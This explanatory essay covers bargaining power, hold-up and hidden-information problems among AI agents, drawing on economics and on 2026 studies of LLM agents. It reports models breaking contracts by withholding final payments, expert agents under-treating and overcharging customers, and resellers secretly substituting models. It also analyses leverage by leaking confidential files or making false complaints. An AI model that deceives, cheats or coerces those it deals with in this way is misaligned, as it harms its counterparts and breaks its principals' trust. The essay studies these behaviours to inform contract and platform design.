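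These experiments support the direction of Emerson's theory more than any exact formula based on it. Cook and Toshio Yamagishi developed a version of the theory in which two partners agree on terms that leave them equally dependent on each other. In 1993 they found that people in strong positions earned more, as their version predicted. But when David Willer and Pamela Emanuelson compared ten theories of exchange in 2008, this version ranked ninth. Willer and other colleagues later found that power tends to decline as networks become denser. That seems plausible for AI agents too, since each added connection may give a weak agent another alternative.

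Weak participants can also join forces. In a 1984 experiment, Cook and Mary Gillmore let the two weaker members of a three-person network form a coalition against the stronger one. Many did, especially where the imbalance was severe, and profits became almost equal. A delegator with two competing suppliers could similarly lose its advantage if the suppliers agreed on a joint price.

All these studies involved negotiated terms. Peer agents may instead help each other without agreeing on what they will get in return. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* predicted that people would use power less in such relationships, and its experiment partly supported the prediction.

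### Balanced outcomes

In 2008, Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos brought a more precise way of predicting these deals into computer science. In their networks, each agent can make only one deal. An outcome is stable if no two agents could both do better by leaving their current deals and dealing with each other. In the line of three, giving all 24 points to the middle agent is stable because neither end agent can offer it more. But stability alone often allows many ways to divide the points. For example, two agents with nobody else to deal with could divide theirs in any way.

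A balanced outcome is a stable outcome in which every pair that makes a deal splits its surplus equally. Each agent gets what it could obtain from its best alternative in the network, plus half of what remains. This is the Nash solution, except that the alternatives depend on the other deals.

A line of four shows how the prices settle. The two inner agents each have two neighbours, and the end agents have one. Suppose that every pair begins with an equal split of its 24 points:

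1. Each inner agent could get 12 from the other inner agent, while its end neighbour has no alternative. The inner agent therefore gets 12 plus half of the remaining 12, or 18.
2. But now the other inner agent also expects 18 from its own end neighbour. It would leave only 6 for an inner agent that approached it. With this weaker alternative, each inner agent gets 6 plus half of 18, or 15.
3. An inner agent that expects 15 would leave 9 for the other, so each inner agent's share rises to 16.5.

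The changes shrink until each inner agent has 16 points and each end agent has 8. An inner agent's alternative is then worth 8 points, so the agent gets those 8 plus half of the remaining 16, for a total of 16.

The bargaining theories differ here too. If the inner agents can get their alternatives only by leaving, all four agents might receive 12 each. An inner agent would then gain nothing by leaving, because its alternative is also worth 12. The middle agent in the line of three can gain by leaving, because the excluded agent will always bid for its business. Researchers make a related distinction between strong-power networks, where position lets some people take much more than others, and weak-power networks, where profits are more even.

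Some networks have no balanced outcome. If three agents can all deal with one another and each pair has 24 points to share, one agent is always left out. That agent can always offer one of the others a better deal, so no arrangement is stable. An automated market with this structure might keep renegotiating until a deadline or a rule stopped it.

Kleinberg and Tardos gave an efficient method for finding balanced outcomes wherever they exist, but it requires someone to see the whole network. In *Convergence of Local Dynamics to Balanced Outcomes in Exchange Networks*, Azar, Birnbaum and colleagues (2009) asked whether agents could reach a balanced outcome quickly by adjusting their own deals. They gave a partial answer using a simple rule for rebalancing one pair at a time. Local adjustment is more realistic for agents with different owners, since none is likely to know everyone else's alternatives.

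### Measuring power by the weakness of neighbours

Bozzo and Franceschet turned the same intuition into a measure that gives every agent a score. In its simplest form, an agent's power x_i is the sum of the reciprocals of its neighbours' scores:

x_i = Σ 1/x_j, taken over every neighbour j.

A neighbour with a score of 0.5 adds 2 to the agent's power, while one with a score of 4 adds only 0.25. Agents gain power from having many neighbours and from having weak ones. The definition is circular because the neighbours' scores depend on their own neighbours. A computer can usually find the scores by starting with the same score for every agent and repeatedly recalculating.

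The equation has no exact solution for some networks, including the line of three. If the middle agent's score is m, each end agent's score is 1/m. The middle agent's score would then have to be m + m, which cannot equal m if m is positive. Bozzo and Franceschet get around this by giving every agent a small link to itself, which represents a little power that doesn't come from the network.

With their usual value of 0.15 for this link, the middle agent scores about 3.7 and each end agent about 0.54, a ratio of nearly seven to one. Reducing the link to 0.05 raises the ratio to about twenty to one, even though the network hasn't changed. The ranking is the same in both cases, and Bozzo and Franceschet found that small corrections changed the rankings little in the real network they tested. The score is therefore more useful for finding agents in strong positions than for predicting prices,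 which also depend on the value of the work and on switching costs. A ratio of seven doesn't mean the middle agent will earn seven times as much. Other ways of finding critical agents, including the Shapley value, measure what each agent contributes to whole groups.

### Demands and threats

An agent can use leverage just by asking for better terms. Before B starts, A can say that it will pay no more than 40, because C charges 40. The demand is credible, meaning that A would be willing to switch to C if B refused. After B starts, A could make the same demand but would lose by switching, so B can safely refuse.

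B can also threaten to withhold its work. At a price of 60, B gains 40, so it would not walk away permanently unless another client offered it more. But it might credibly threaten to delay if it would lose less than A by waiting. In one version of the alternating-offers model, each party loses a fixed amount in every round without a deal. If B loses even slightly less per round than A, B gets all 80 when it makes the first offer, and when A makes the first offer, A keeps only the amount B would lose in one round. Few real negotiations are probably this lopsided, but the result explains why an agent with a deadline should be careful about revealing it.

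A threat to harm works differently, because it can leave A worse off than if it had never dealt with B. In 1953 Nash extended his theory to cases where each side can bind itself to a threat before bargaining begins. Suppose there is no C, and B can leak confidential files, which would reduce A's payoff by 50 and its own by 10. If B binds itself to leak the files unless they agree, the disagreement payoffs become −50 for A and −10 for B. The surplus from a deal is now 140, so each agent gets 70 more than it would without a deal. A ends up with 20 and B with 60, which raises the price from 60 to 80.

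If A could commit to responding with a false complaint that would cost B 30 and A nothing, the price would drop to 65. The agent that can do more damage while losing less has the advantage. It needs only access to something that matters to the other agent, not a scarce skill. Even a delegatee that is easy to replace could therefore have this leverage if its delegator gave it too many permissions.

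B's threat is weak if B is free to change its mind. Once A has refused to pay, leaking the files would leave B 10 worse off and gain it nothing. The threat becomes credible if B has bound itself in advance, or if its owner expects to profit later from a reputation for carrying out threats. The economist Thomas Schelling stressed how difficult it is for people to make binding commitments, but it may be easier for software agents in some cases. An owner could write a limit into an agent's code, prevent the agent from changing it and show the code to the other side. However, the other side would have to believe that the owner couldn't step in.

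Two commitments can also prevent a profitable deal. If A commits to accepting no less than 50 and B to accepting no less than 40 from a deal worth 80, their demands total 90 and both get nothing. The economist Vincent Crawford modelled parties who commit to demands before they know how hard it will be to back down. He found that they may fail to agree, and that making it harder to back down doesn't necessarily make failure less likely.

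A strong agent may not need to threaten anyone. *Exchange Interdependence and Interfirm Interaction* studied dealings between firms in a simulated supply channel. A growing power advantage brought more demands, rather than the increase in threats and punishments the researchers had expected. Perhaps the weaker side already understood what could happen if it refused. Counting explicit threats could therefore miss much of the leverage in a group of agents.

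### Extortion by commitment

An agent can sometimes gain leverage from commitment alone, even if neither side depends more on the other. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed this in 2012 with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, each gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

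Press and Dyson found strategies that force a fixed relationship between the players' long-run scores. One player can ensure, for example, that its average score exceeds 1 by three times as much as the other's does. It does this by cooperating with a probability that depends only on the previous round:

- 11/13 if both players cooperated
- 1/2 if it cooperated and the other player defected
- 7/26 if it defected and the other player cooperated
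- 0 if both defected

A player that faces this strategy and adjusts to raise its own score will learn to cooperate every time. It then averages about 1.91 points per round, while the extortionist averages about 3.73. If both had always cooperated, each would have received 3 points per round.

The strategy works only on an opponent that adapts. If the opponent always defects, both players soon fall to 1 point per round. Compared with giving in, the opponent then loses about 0.91 points per round and the extortionist loses about 2.73. An opponent that recognises the strategy can therefore refuse to adapt until the extortionist offers better terms, because it loses less by waiting than the extortionist does. Two players that both commit to this strategy also end up with 1 point each, since they cannot both be three times as far above 1 as the other.

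## What happens when one agent must invest before the price is agreed?

In the calculations so far, A and B agreed on a price before B spent anything. Suppose instead that C is unavailable and B must first spend its 20 on a tool that reads A's archive and is useless to any other client. Once B has built the tool, its 20 is gone whether or not they reach a deal, so they bargain over the full 100 that A earns for the report. An equal split gives B a price of 50. B keeps 30 after its costs, whereas it would have kept 40 if they had agreed on a price in advance.

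B should still take this job. But if the tool cost 60, B would be paid 50 and lose 10, so it should refuse, even though the job would leave the two agents 40 better off in total. B's position is even weaker if A can name a final price. A could offer 1, and B would have to accept or get nothing.

When one agent must invest before the price is agreed, the other can take the value of that investment by setting the terms after it is sunk. This is called hold-up. It can do harm even when nobody is exploited, because an agent that expects it doesn't invest. A useful tool would then never be built, and no unfair price would appear in the records.

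### Why an ordinary contract may not help

Watson and Wignall credit Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, and Oliver Williamson with first describing the problem. Appropriable rents are the part of an investment's earnings that the investor would lose by taking it elsewhere. B's tool is worth nothing to anyone but A, so all of its earnings are at risk. If another client would pay 15 for it, A could not push the price below 15.

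Agents can agree on terms before investing, but real contracts are incomplete, meaning they don't cover everything that might happen. Williamson attributed this to the limits of human reasoning. In 1996 Benjamin Klein argued that even far-sighted parties leave gaps on purpose when filling them would cost more than it is worth. In *That Great Klein (1996) Paper*, a different Klein (2009) considers Benjamin Klein's explanation closer to mainstream economics than Williamson's.

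AI agents can probably draft clauses more cheaply than lawyers can, which should leave fewer of the contractual gaps that Benjamin Klein described. Proving performance is a harder problem. A may be able to see that B's tool reads its archive well, but a contract can't make the payment depend on this unless a court or an automated arbitrator can check it.

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, and later Hart and John Moore, asked who should hold residual control, the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. The party with this right can refuse access to something the other needs, so it gets better terms after the investment. The other party expects this and invests less. Williamson and Klein's group had worried more about the waste from haggling after the investment. Software agents can haggle in seconds, so for them underinvestment is probably the bigger loss.

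Common ownership removes much of the difficulty, because a firm that owns both A and B can order the tool to be built. Agents with different owners need a contract that works even though nobody can prove how well the investor did its job.

### Solving a hold-up game backwards

In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested several such contracts. In their game, a seller can adapt a product for one buyer at a cost of 8 (all amounts are in thousands of dollars). The product is worth 10 to the buyer without the adaptation, 22 with it, and nothing to anyone else. Adapting therefore adds 12 in value, or 4 after the cost. The buyer sees whether the seller adapted, but no court can verify it.

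Without a contract, the buyer names a price and the seller accepts or refuses. Refusing would not recover any money the seller has already spent, so the seller should accept even a price of 1, and the buyer has no reason to offer more, whatever the product is worth to it. The seller can predict this before deciding whether to adapt the product. Adapting would cost it 8 without raising the price, so it sells the plain product, and the two miss the gain of 4.

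The seller would not adapt the product even if the negotiation were less one-sided and the two always split the product's value equally. The seller would get 11 for an adapted product and 5 for a plain one, and the extra 6 would not cover the cost of 8. Adapting would be profitable only if the seller received more than two-thirds of the added value.

A fixed price of 15 fails for a different reason. The seller gets 15 whether or not it adapts, so it doesn't spend the 8 on adapting. The buyer would then pay 15 for something worth 10, so it refuses to sign.

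An option lets the buyer purchase at 15 after seeing what the seller did. If the buyer declines, no later sale is possible. The buyer would gain 7 from an adapted product and lose 5 on a plain one, so it will buy only if the seller adapts. The seller then earns 15 − 8 = 7.

Now suppose the buyer may decline the option and name its own price. Once the seller has adapted, the buyer can get the product for 1 rather than 15. A seller that foresees this won't adapt, just as it wouldn't without a contract.

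### What agents and people did

Yao and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 (from Anthropic) and GPT-6.1 Sol (from OpenAI) play the game under these four arrangements and a fifth, which had no contract but mentioned 15 in the instructions as a commonly quoted, non-binding price. They wrote 96 business scenarios, such as an aquarium buying a water treatment unit. Each scenario ran under all five arrangements with each of three model pairings, for a total of 1,440 games: an Opus seller with a Sol buyer, the reverse, and Sol on both sides. Half of the scenarios used the numbers above and half tripled them. Each agent received the rules and payoffs, along with instructions to maximise its own side's profit, and the two agents would never meet again.

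In *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) had already tested four of the arrangements in a laboratory experiment with 960 human participants, using the same numbers in euros. The table gives the share of pairs in which the seller adapted.

| Arrangement | Should the seller adapt, in theory? | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | No | 41.5% (22 of 53) | 0% |
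| Reference price | No | – | 0% |
| Fixed price | No | 23.4% (15 of 64) | 0% |
| Option without renegotiation | Yes | 90.9% (50 of 55) | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | No | 67.2% (43 of 64) | 0% |

The agents did what the theory predicts in every game. Sellers adapted in all 288 games with the non-renegotiable option. In the 864 games with a reference price, a renegotiable option or no contract, every seller sold a plain product, nearly always at a price of 0 or 1. In the fixed-price games, every seller signed and every buyer refused.

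People and agents differed most under the renegotiable option. People invested far more often with this option than with no contract. Fairness might explain why they sometimes invested without a contract, since a seller may trust the buyer to share the gain. But fairness alone doesn't explain the difference, because the buyer is equally free to set the price in both cases. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract served as a reference point, an idea from Hart and Moore. After signing a contract with a price of 15, both sides may have felt that the seller was owed about 15.

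The agents showed no sign of this. Mentioning the 15 as a reference price led to no adaptations, and neither did writing it into a renegotiable option. Some contract terms used in trade between people may work only through people's sense of what they owe each other, so a firm that reuses those terms with agents could lose a protection it didn't know it relied on.

### Were the agents only repeating a textbook?

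No seller adapted without protection, so Yao and colleagues tested separately how buyer agents would treat one that did. In half of the 768 trials, they told the buyer that the seller had already adapted. No buyer offered more than 1, though the product was worth 22, or 66 with the tripled numbers. Sellers who adapted and accepted these offers would have lost between 7.8 and 8 on average, almost the entire cost of adapting, so the sellers' caution in the games was justified.

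The agents did not need an explicit instruction to maximise profit to behave this way. In another 1,152 games, half without that instruction, they still always adapted with the non-renegotiable option and never with no contract or the renegotiable one. However, they may have inferred the goal from their roles as sales or procurement agents, and one of the two versions of the rules still described the payoffs as profit.

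A more serious worry is that a model may have learned from the standard classroom example of hold-up that options protect investment, and so adapts whenever it sees one. Yao and colleagues therefore changed the numbers to make adapting the wrong choice. In one case, adapting cost 8, the plain product was worth 14 to the buyer, and the option price was 10. The buyer would purchase even the plain product, so adapting would only waste money. All 48 games of this kind reached the seller's decision, and no seller adapted.

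In other games, adapting would have won the sale at a loss, for example when the option price was 21 but adapting cost 30. There is less evidence from these games because Sol sellers and some buyers refused to sign such contracts. Only nine games reached the seller's decision, all with Opus as the seller, and again no seller adapted. The agents' choices followed the payoffs they faced wherever the test could distinguish this from recalling a rule, which is evidence against simple recall.

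The last part of the study reversed the roles, so the buyer invested, and it faced a pricing program instead of another agent. The buyer chose an investment level from 0 to 3. In one scenario, a film studio's contract was worth 80 at level 0, 145 at level 1, 167.5 at level 2 and 172.5 at level 3, and each level above 0 cost another 15. If the program sets the price, it takes all but 0.5 of the value, so the studio should invest nothing. If the studio sets the price, the program accepts 0.5, and the studio does best at level 2, where it keeps 137 after paying for the investment. Opus and Sol chose the best level in all 768 of their decisions.

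Two smaller models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, nearly always correctly invested nothing when the program set the price. They did much worse when they set the price themselves. The best possible average was 137, and Luna fell short of it by 88.9 and Haiku by 31.8. Most of the loss came from offering far more than the program would have accepted, and the rest came from choosing the wrong investment. Telling the models what the program would accept cut the losses to 37.2 for Luna and 5.1 for Haiku. Their stronger position was of limited use when they couldn't work out how little the program would accept.

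### How far the results reach

The study is a preprint about one game with few possible moves. Real agents would rarely have a list of exact payoffs, and they might haggle, make promises or argue about fairness, which these agents could not do. Most of the scenarios changed only the business setting and the wording, so the 1,440 games are closer to many repetitions of five decisions than to 1,440 different tests. Sol took part in every game between two agents, and Opus never played against itself.

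The comparison with people also draws on two experiments that used different instructions, incentives and interfaces. Running people and agents through the same procedure would be safer. Still, small differences in procedure could not easily explain a gap between 67.2 percent and zero.

It matters more that the parties meet only once. Bruttel and Eisenkopf (2017) include reputation and relational contracts among the explanations for why people often cooperate when formal rights protect them poorly. Relational contracts are informal understandings that the parties keep for the sake of future dealings. Yao and colleagues excluded both by design, and acknowledge that renegotiable contracts might work better where reputation or relational contracts exist. Between single-task agents, both would have to depend on the owners' future dealings.

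### The option that nobody can renegotiate

The non-renegotiable option works because the seller is paid only if the buyer purchases, and the buyer purchases only if the product is worth more than the price. The buyer's choice therefore replaces a court's judgment of whether the seller adapted.

The price has to be right. If c is the cost of adapting, L the plain product's value to the buyer, H the adapted product's value and K the option price, the condition is

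max(L, c) < K < H.

If the price K is below L, the buyer will purchase even the plain product, so the seller doesn't need to adapt. If K is below c, the seller loses money by adapting. If K is above H, the buyer won't purchase at all. In the main game, any price between 10 and 22 avoids all three problems. A price of 11 gives the seller 3 and the buyer 11, while a price of 21 gives the seller 13 and the buyer 1.

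But the buyer might not accept every price in this range. In the experiment, refusing to sign left both sides with nothing. If refusal led instead to a sale without a contract, the buyer could get the plain product for almost nothing and keep about 10. The option at 15 gives it only 7, so it would do better to refuse, while at 11 both sides would gain by signing. A seller that wants this protection may therefore have to give the buyer most of the benefit. The seller also has to know roughly what the product is worth to the buyer, and the buyer may have reason to hide that value.

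Ruling out renegotiation is harder than choosing a price. Suppose the seller has adapted and the buyer declines the option. The product is now worth 22 to the buyer and nothing to the seller, so both would gain from a sale at any price between 0 and 22. The ban on renegotiation requires them to leave the product unsold, but either can propose to ignore it, and courts generally let two parties replace a contract that both want to change. In the experiment, the rules of the game enforced the ban, so the agents didn't have to enforce it themselves.

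Software could make the commitment more believable. B might place its data with a program that releases it for 15 and deletes it after a deadline. But B could keep a copy, or its owner could agree on a different price with A's owner, so the ban on renegotiation would have to cover both possibilities. The ban could also prevent a sale that would benefit both parties. If the buyer's needs changed and the adapted product turned out to be worth only 14, the buyer would refuse to pay 15, and the parties couldn't agree on a lower price.

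Renegotiation threatens some investments less than others. Yao and colleagues cite theoretical work by Georg Nöldeke and Klaus Schmidt, and by Aaron Edlin and Stefan Reichelstein, on contracts that protect an investment that benefits the investor, even when the parties can renegotiate. Yeon-Koo Che and Donald Hausch showed that a contract may be no better than none when the investment benefits the other side. An agent that builds a tool to do a client's work more cheaply is closer to the case where contracts can help. An agent that tailors its output to the client is in Che and Hausch's case, so delegators who want customised work should expect a harder problem.

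### Do agents keep the contracts they sign?

Even a well-designed contract needs somebody to enforce it. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, studied contracts that the parties could break. In their main setting, a customer and a caterer agree on dishes, prices and a schedule in ordinary language, then carry out the contract over 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. Ingredients may spoil or rise in price during that time, but the parties can't renegotiate.

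The researchers gave Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol ready-made contracts and programmed partners, so that they could test whether the models kept a contract separately from how they negotiated one. One type of partner kept its side of the contract for as long as the model did. Against this partner, the models broke the contract in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol broke it in 90 percent of games as the customer, usually by withholding the last payment after the caterer had delivered everything. It earned 366 on average, compared with 344 for a program that honoured the contract. Making the contracts easier to fulfil didn't make the models more reliable.

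The withheld payment is a form of hold-up, because the caterer has already spent its money and has nothing left to withhold in return. Paying in smaller steps would reduce how much the caterer could lose at the end, but the last payment would still be at risk. Suppliers also broke contracts, including one Opus supplier that stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients.

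The rate fell sharply, to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, when the prompt forbade the models to break a contract first or described institutional incentives such as future dealings with the same partner. The models also earned less with these prompts, and as suppliers they earned much less than the program that honoured its contracts. An owner who wants profit therefore has a reason to leave such instructions out, which is why Sajja and Zimmermann doubt that prompts can replace real penalties.

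The agents also left obvious gaps in the contracts they negotiated. Without prompting, none added a clause for events such as a failed delivery. In one of the most unpredictable settings, only three of nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. Being able to draft clauses easily had not made the contracts more complete. Prompting did produce more clauses for such events, but they hardly improved the chance that the parties could fulfil the contract.

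*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) tests what happens when contracts are enforced automatically. Two agents cross a small board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each square. One starts with almost only red chips and the other with almost only blue, so they often need each other's help. They can promise to pay for each other's moves, but without a contract either can break its promise. The six models tested broke an average of 32 percent of their promises this way.

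In the most successful version, the agents agreed before the game which squares each would pay for, and a program then made the payments. An agent that had run out of the promised chips scored zero. The two agents' combined score rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. On boards where only one agent could finish alone, the dependent agent, which had more to lose from a broken promise, scored 68 percent higher, while the independent agent's score did not change significantly.

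Contracts in ordinary language did worse, although another model enforced them. On boards where each agent needed the other, both agents finished in 46 percent of games with these contracts, compared with 61 percent without a contract and 79 percent with the programmed one. The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares as the programmed ones, but the agents seemed to treat them as sufficient and turned down extra trades they still needed.

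Enforcing a contract can lock in a strong agent's advantage as well as protect a weak agent. When the agents bargained over points instead of squares, the contracts were often lopsided, and on boards where only one agent was dependent, 39 percent gave points to just one side. The independent agent gained 7.4 points on average when it made a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The models were older and each played against a copy of itself, usually once per board, so these results are better evidence about the types of contract than about what current models would demand.

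### When a platform can shut the agent out

An investor can also be vulnerable to a third party that controls access. Suppose a user sets up an agent to compare products and place orders through the user's account on a shopping site. The user spends time describing preferences, and the agent's provider builds software that works with that site. The site can then block automated access or charge for it.

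Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, analyse this as a question of residual control. The user may already search and buy by hand, but it is unsettled who decides whether software may do the same on the user's behalf. Zhang and Xu define a delegation right as a user's right to authorise a software agent to do so, within the user's existing permissions and for as long as the user allows it.

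In their model the user, the provider and the platform all invest before they bargain. They then divide the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the three could join. Let V be the net value when all three cooperate. Let x be what the user and the provider could achieve without the platform's cooperation, y what the user and the platform could achieve without the provider, and z what the provider and the platform could achieve without the user. The shares are:

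- user: (2V + x + y − 2z)/6
- provider: (2V + x + z − 2y)/6
- platform: (2V + y + z − 2x)/6

x is zero if the platform has a veto and positive if the user has a protected right to delegate. With that right, the user and the provider each gain x/6 and the platform loses x/3. Since x grows with the amount the user and the provider invest, the right gives both a further reason to invest. A veto removes that reason, even if the platform never uses the veto.

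An unconditional right to delegate can also cause harm, because an agent might overload a site, weaken its fraud checks or leak private information. On a messaging service, an agent could expose messages from people who never agreed to its being there. V is net of expected harm, so the provider receives only a third of the benefit from reducing that harm but pays the full cost of precautions, and will tend to take too few.

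This part of the argument is less complete than the part about investment. The provider receives the same third under a platform veto, so in the basic model a veto gives it no stronger reason to be careful. To show when platform control would be better, Zhang and Xu raise the baseline risk and assume that only 15 percent of the provider's investment goes towards security under user control. The comparison depends heavily on such assumptions.

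Their compromise, certified delegation, makes an agent's right to use the platform conditional. The platform may shut out an agent that fails a standard for expected harm, but it may not refuse one that meets the standard just because it is software. The requirements could include proof of the user's permission, a way to withdraw it, activity logs, limits on how fast the agent sends requests, and restrictions on the data it collects. A provider that meets them can invest without fearing an arbitrary ban.

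The standard is hard to set because a lenient one leaves too much risk and a strict one may cost the provider more to meet than access is worth. If it does, the provider stays uncertified and the platform keeps its veto. In Zhang and Xu's simulation, the best standard was stricter than the provider would have met voluntarily, so the provider might need a subsidy or lower access fees.

The simulation illustrates the idea but can't show how large the benefit would be. Certified delegation beat both alternatives in 13 of 14 versions of the model, but Zhang and Xu chose the parameter values instead of estimating them from real platforms. Some published figures also don't follow from the stated formula, which gives an output of about 16.8 for the ideal investments, whereas the paper reports 12.39. The conclusion that a veto weakens the incentive to invest comes from the algebra and doesn't depend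 on these figures.

Zhang and Xu also discuss who should certify agents. They point out that the platform knows its own systems best but may want to protect its own assistant from competition. A government body would be more neutral but probably slower, so they see advantages in independent auditors under public supervision, especially where the platform competes with the agents it would certify. A platform that ran the certification could regain its veto by writing a standard that its rivals can't meet.

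## What advantage does an agent gain from knowing more than its counterpart?

In the hold-up games, the buyer could see whether the seller had adapted the product, though no court could verify it. A delegator often can't see whether the work was done. If B reports that it checked every figure in the data, A may be unable to tell whether it did.

### The principal-agent problem

In what economists call the principal-agent problem, a delegator (the "principal") needs work from a delegatee that knows more about the job and has interests of its own. The agency loss is the gap between the result the delegator wanted and the one it gets.

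Before the deal, B may hide the fact that its tool misreads older files so that it can win the job. If A can't tell good data agents from bad ones, it will pay only what average work is worth, and the best agents may leave because that price doesn't cover their costs. Economists call this adverse selection, and the classic example is George Akerlof's 1970 account of the market for used cars.

A may also be unable to see what B does during the work, so B can skip checks and save money, a problem known as moral hazard. If A can't judge the result after delivery, it can't learn from experience which agents to avoid.

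Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that systems of language-model agents have the same structure. They define a delegated multi-agent system as one in which a principal agent divides a task among a set of sub-agents. Each sub-agent produces an output from its own local context and any task-specific information it obtains. The principal agent sees these outputs and combines them into one result, for example by voting.

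### What hidden work costs the delegator

Suppose careful work costs B 20 and produces correct data 90 percent of the time, while careless work costs 5 and does so half the time. Correct data is worth 100 to A, and wrong data is worth nothing. If A could watch B, it would pay 20 for careful work and keep 70 on average. If A pays a fixed price without watching, B saves 15 by being careless.

A could instead pay only for correct data. Careful work raises B's chance of payment by 40 percentage points and costs B an extra 15, so the payment must be at least 37.5 to make careful work worthwhile. At that payment, on average, A keeps 56.25 and B earns 13.75 more than its costs. B gets this surplus even if A can name the price and has many other suppliers, because a replacement could hide its effort just as easily.

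A deposit would solve the problem. If B forfeits 13.75 whenever the data is wrong, A can cut the price to 23.75 and keep the full 70. This still requires A to recognise correct data and B to trust A not to report false failures.

An AI delegatee can also hide which model it uses. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model a delegatee that secretly chooses a model and a number of tokens, the small units of text that models process and providers bill for. Quality rises with the number of tokens x but levels off at a ceiling M:

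q = M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where k measures how quickly it levels off. The delegatee receives a share α of the value of the work. If c is the cost of a token relative to that value, the delegatee does nothing unless α is above τ = c/(Mk). Above that point it delivers quality M(1 − τ/α), and the delegator's best share is √τ. If τ is 0.04, for example, the delegator should offer 20 percent and will get 80 percent of the best possible quality.

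If a better but more expensive model is also available, the delegatee may keep using the cheap one until the delegatee's share passes a threshold, and then switch. The delegator may have to pay well above √τ to cause the switch, or accept the cheap model. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their model to six pairs of open-weight models. When simple learning algorithms played both sides, they settled close to the predicted contracts. But the tasks were maths and general-knowledge questions with known answers, so quality was unusually easy to measure.

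*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested how language models respond to similar incentives. An agent could keep a reward for its own work or pay to uncover a danger in another agent's task. Uncovering the danger was always worthwhile for the team, but the agent received only a share of the benefit. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when this would have left it slightly worse off, and always paid when it would have been slightly better off. Other models often paid even at a private loss. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3 percent of such decisions and Claude Fable 5 in 97.9 percent, although both understood the payoffs perfectly.

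The researcher had scripted the other agent's behaviour in this test. When both agents chose freely, Fable was less generous, paying in only 5.6 percent of episodes at a moderate cost. A delegator can't assume that a model that does unrewarded checks in one setting will do them in another.

### Why formal authority is not enough

The principal agent in Rauba and colleagues' definition has all the formal authority. It decides how to divide the task, who does each part and how to combine the results. It can still be the dependent party, because it bases these decisions on what its subagents report. An orchestrator that can't tell which subagent did bad work gains little from the right to dismiss any of them.

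Rauba and colleagues give several reasons why an orchestrator can't simply look inside its subagents. A subagent doesn't automatically pass on everything it reads. Its parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, are hard to interpret even for someone who has them. Its explanation of a decision may differ from the reasoning that produced it. If the subagents did pass on everything, the orchestrator would have to fit it all into its own context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once, which could cancel the benefit of delegating.

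The paper is a position paper and doesn't test these claims. Checking a random sample of the records might be enough to deter careless work, so an orchestrator may not need to read them all. Hidden information does little harm if the agents have the same goal and report truthfully, so the problem is more serious between agents with different owners. The delegator may also be the one with the advantage, for example when an orchestrator misreports the size of a shared budget that only it can see.

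### Services the buyer cannot judge

A credence good is a product or service whose buyer can't tell, even afterwards, whether it was the right one or whether the seller delivered it as promised. A driver whose car runs again may not know whether it needed a new gearbox or only a new fuse. The seller can cheat by providing too little to solve the problem, by providing more than the buyer needs, or by charging for more than it provided. A security agent that reviews a program could skim code that needs a full audit, run a full audit when a skim would be enough, or skim the code and bill for a full audit.

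Buyers of access to AI models already face this problem. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited "shadow APIs", services that resell access to commercial models without documenting where their answers come from. They tested 24 connections to named models through three popular resellers, and 45.83 percent failed a test that identifies a model from its answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 percent of a set of medical questions correctly through the official service, but about 37 percent through the resellers. The identification test can make mistakes, and the audit doesn't show what the resellers intended, but their customers were clearly not getting the same service.

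*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a provider can raise its profit by secretly substituting a smaller or compressed model, which is hard to detect from the answers alone. According to *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), providers that bill by the token can also gain by overstating the number of tokens, and users can't prove it.

### A market of language-model experts

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated a credence-goods market with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in every role. Four experts competed for four consumers. Each consumer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the experts could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both. A consumer received 10 for a solved problem, minus the price, or 1.6 for staying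 out of the market.

The experts set a price for each treatment, and the consumers then chose an expert or stayed out. The researchers compared three conditions. With no rules, an expert could give either treatment and charge either price. Under verifiability, it had to charge for the treatment it gave. Under liability, it had to solve the problem but could still overcharge.

When the market lasted one round and had no rules, GPT-5.1 experts without a stated objective always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Consumers stayed away and no trade took place. When the market lasted 16 rounds, prices fell and most consumers entered, but the cheating continued. The table compares the 16-round markets with an experiment on people published by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter in 2011. Under-treatment means giving the cheap treatment for a big problem.

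| | People | GPT-5.1, no objective | GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-treatment, no rules | 73% | 99.8% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Under-treatment, reputation | 64% | 86.7% | 100% | 4.6% |
| Under-treatment, verifiability | 53% | 100% | 97% | 0.2% |
| Under-treatment, both | 36% | 99.4% | 100% | 2.3% |
| Overcharging, no rules | 79% | 61.5% | 99.4% | 3.8% |
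| Overcharging, reputation | 62% | 100% | 95.4% | 20.6% |

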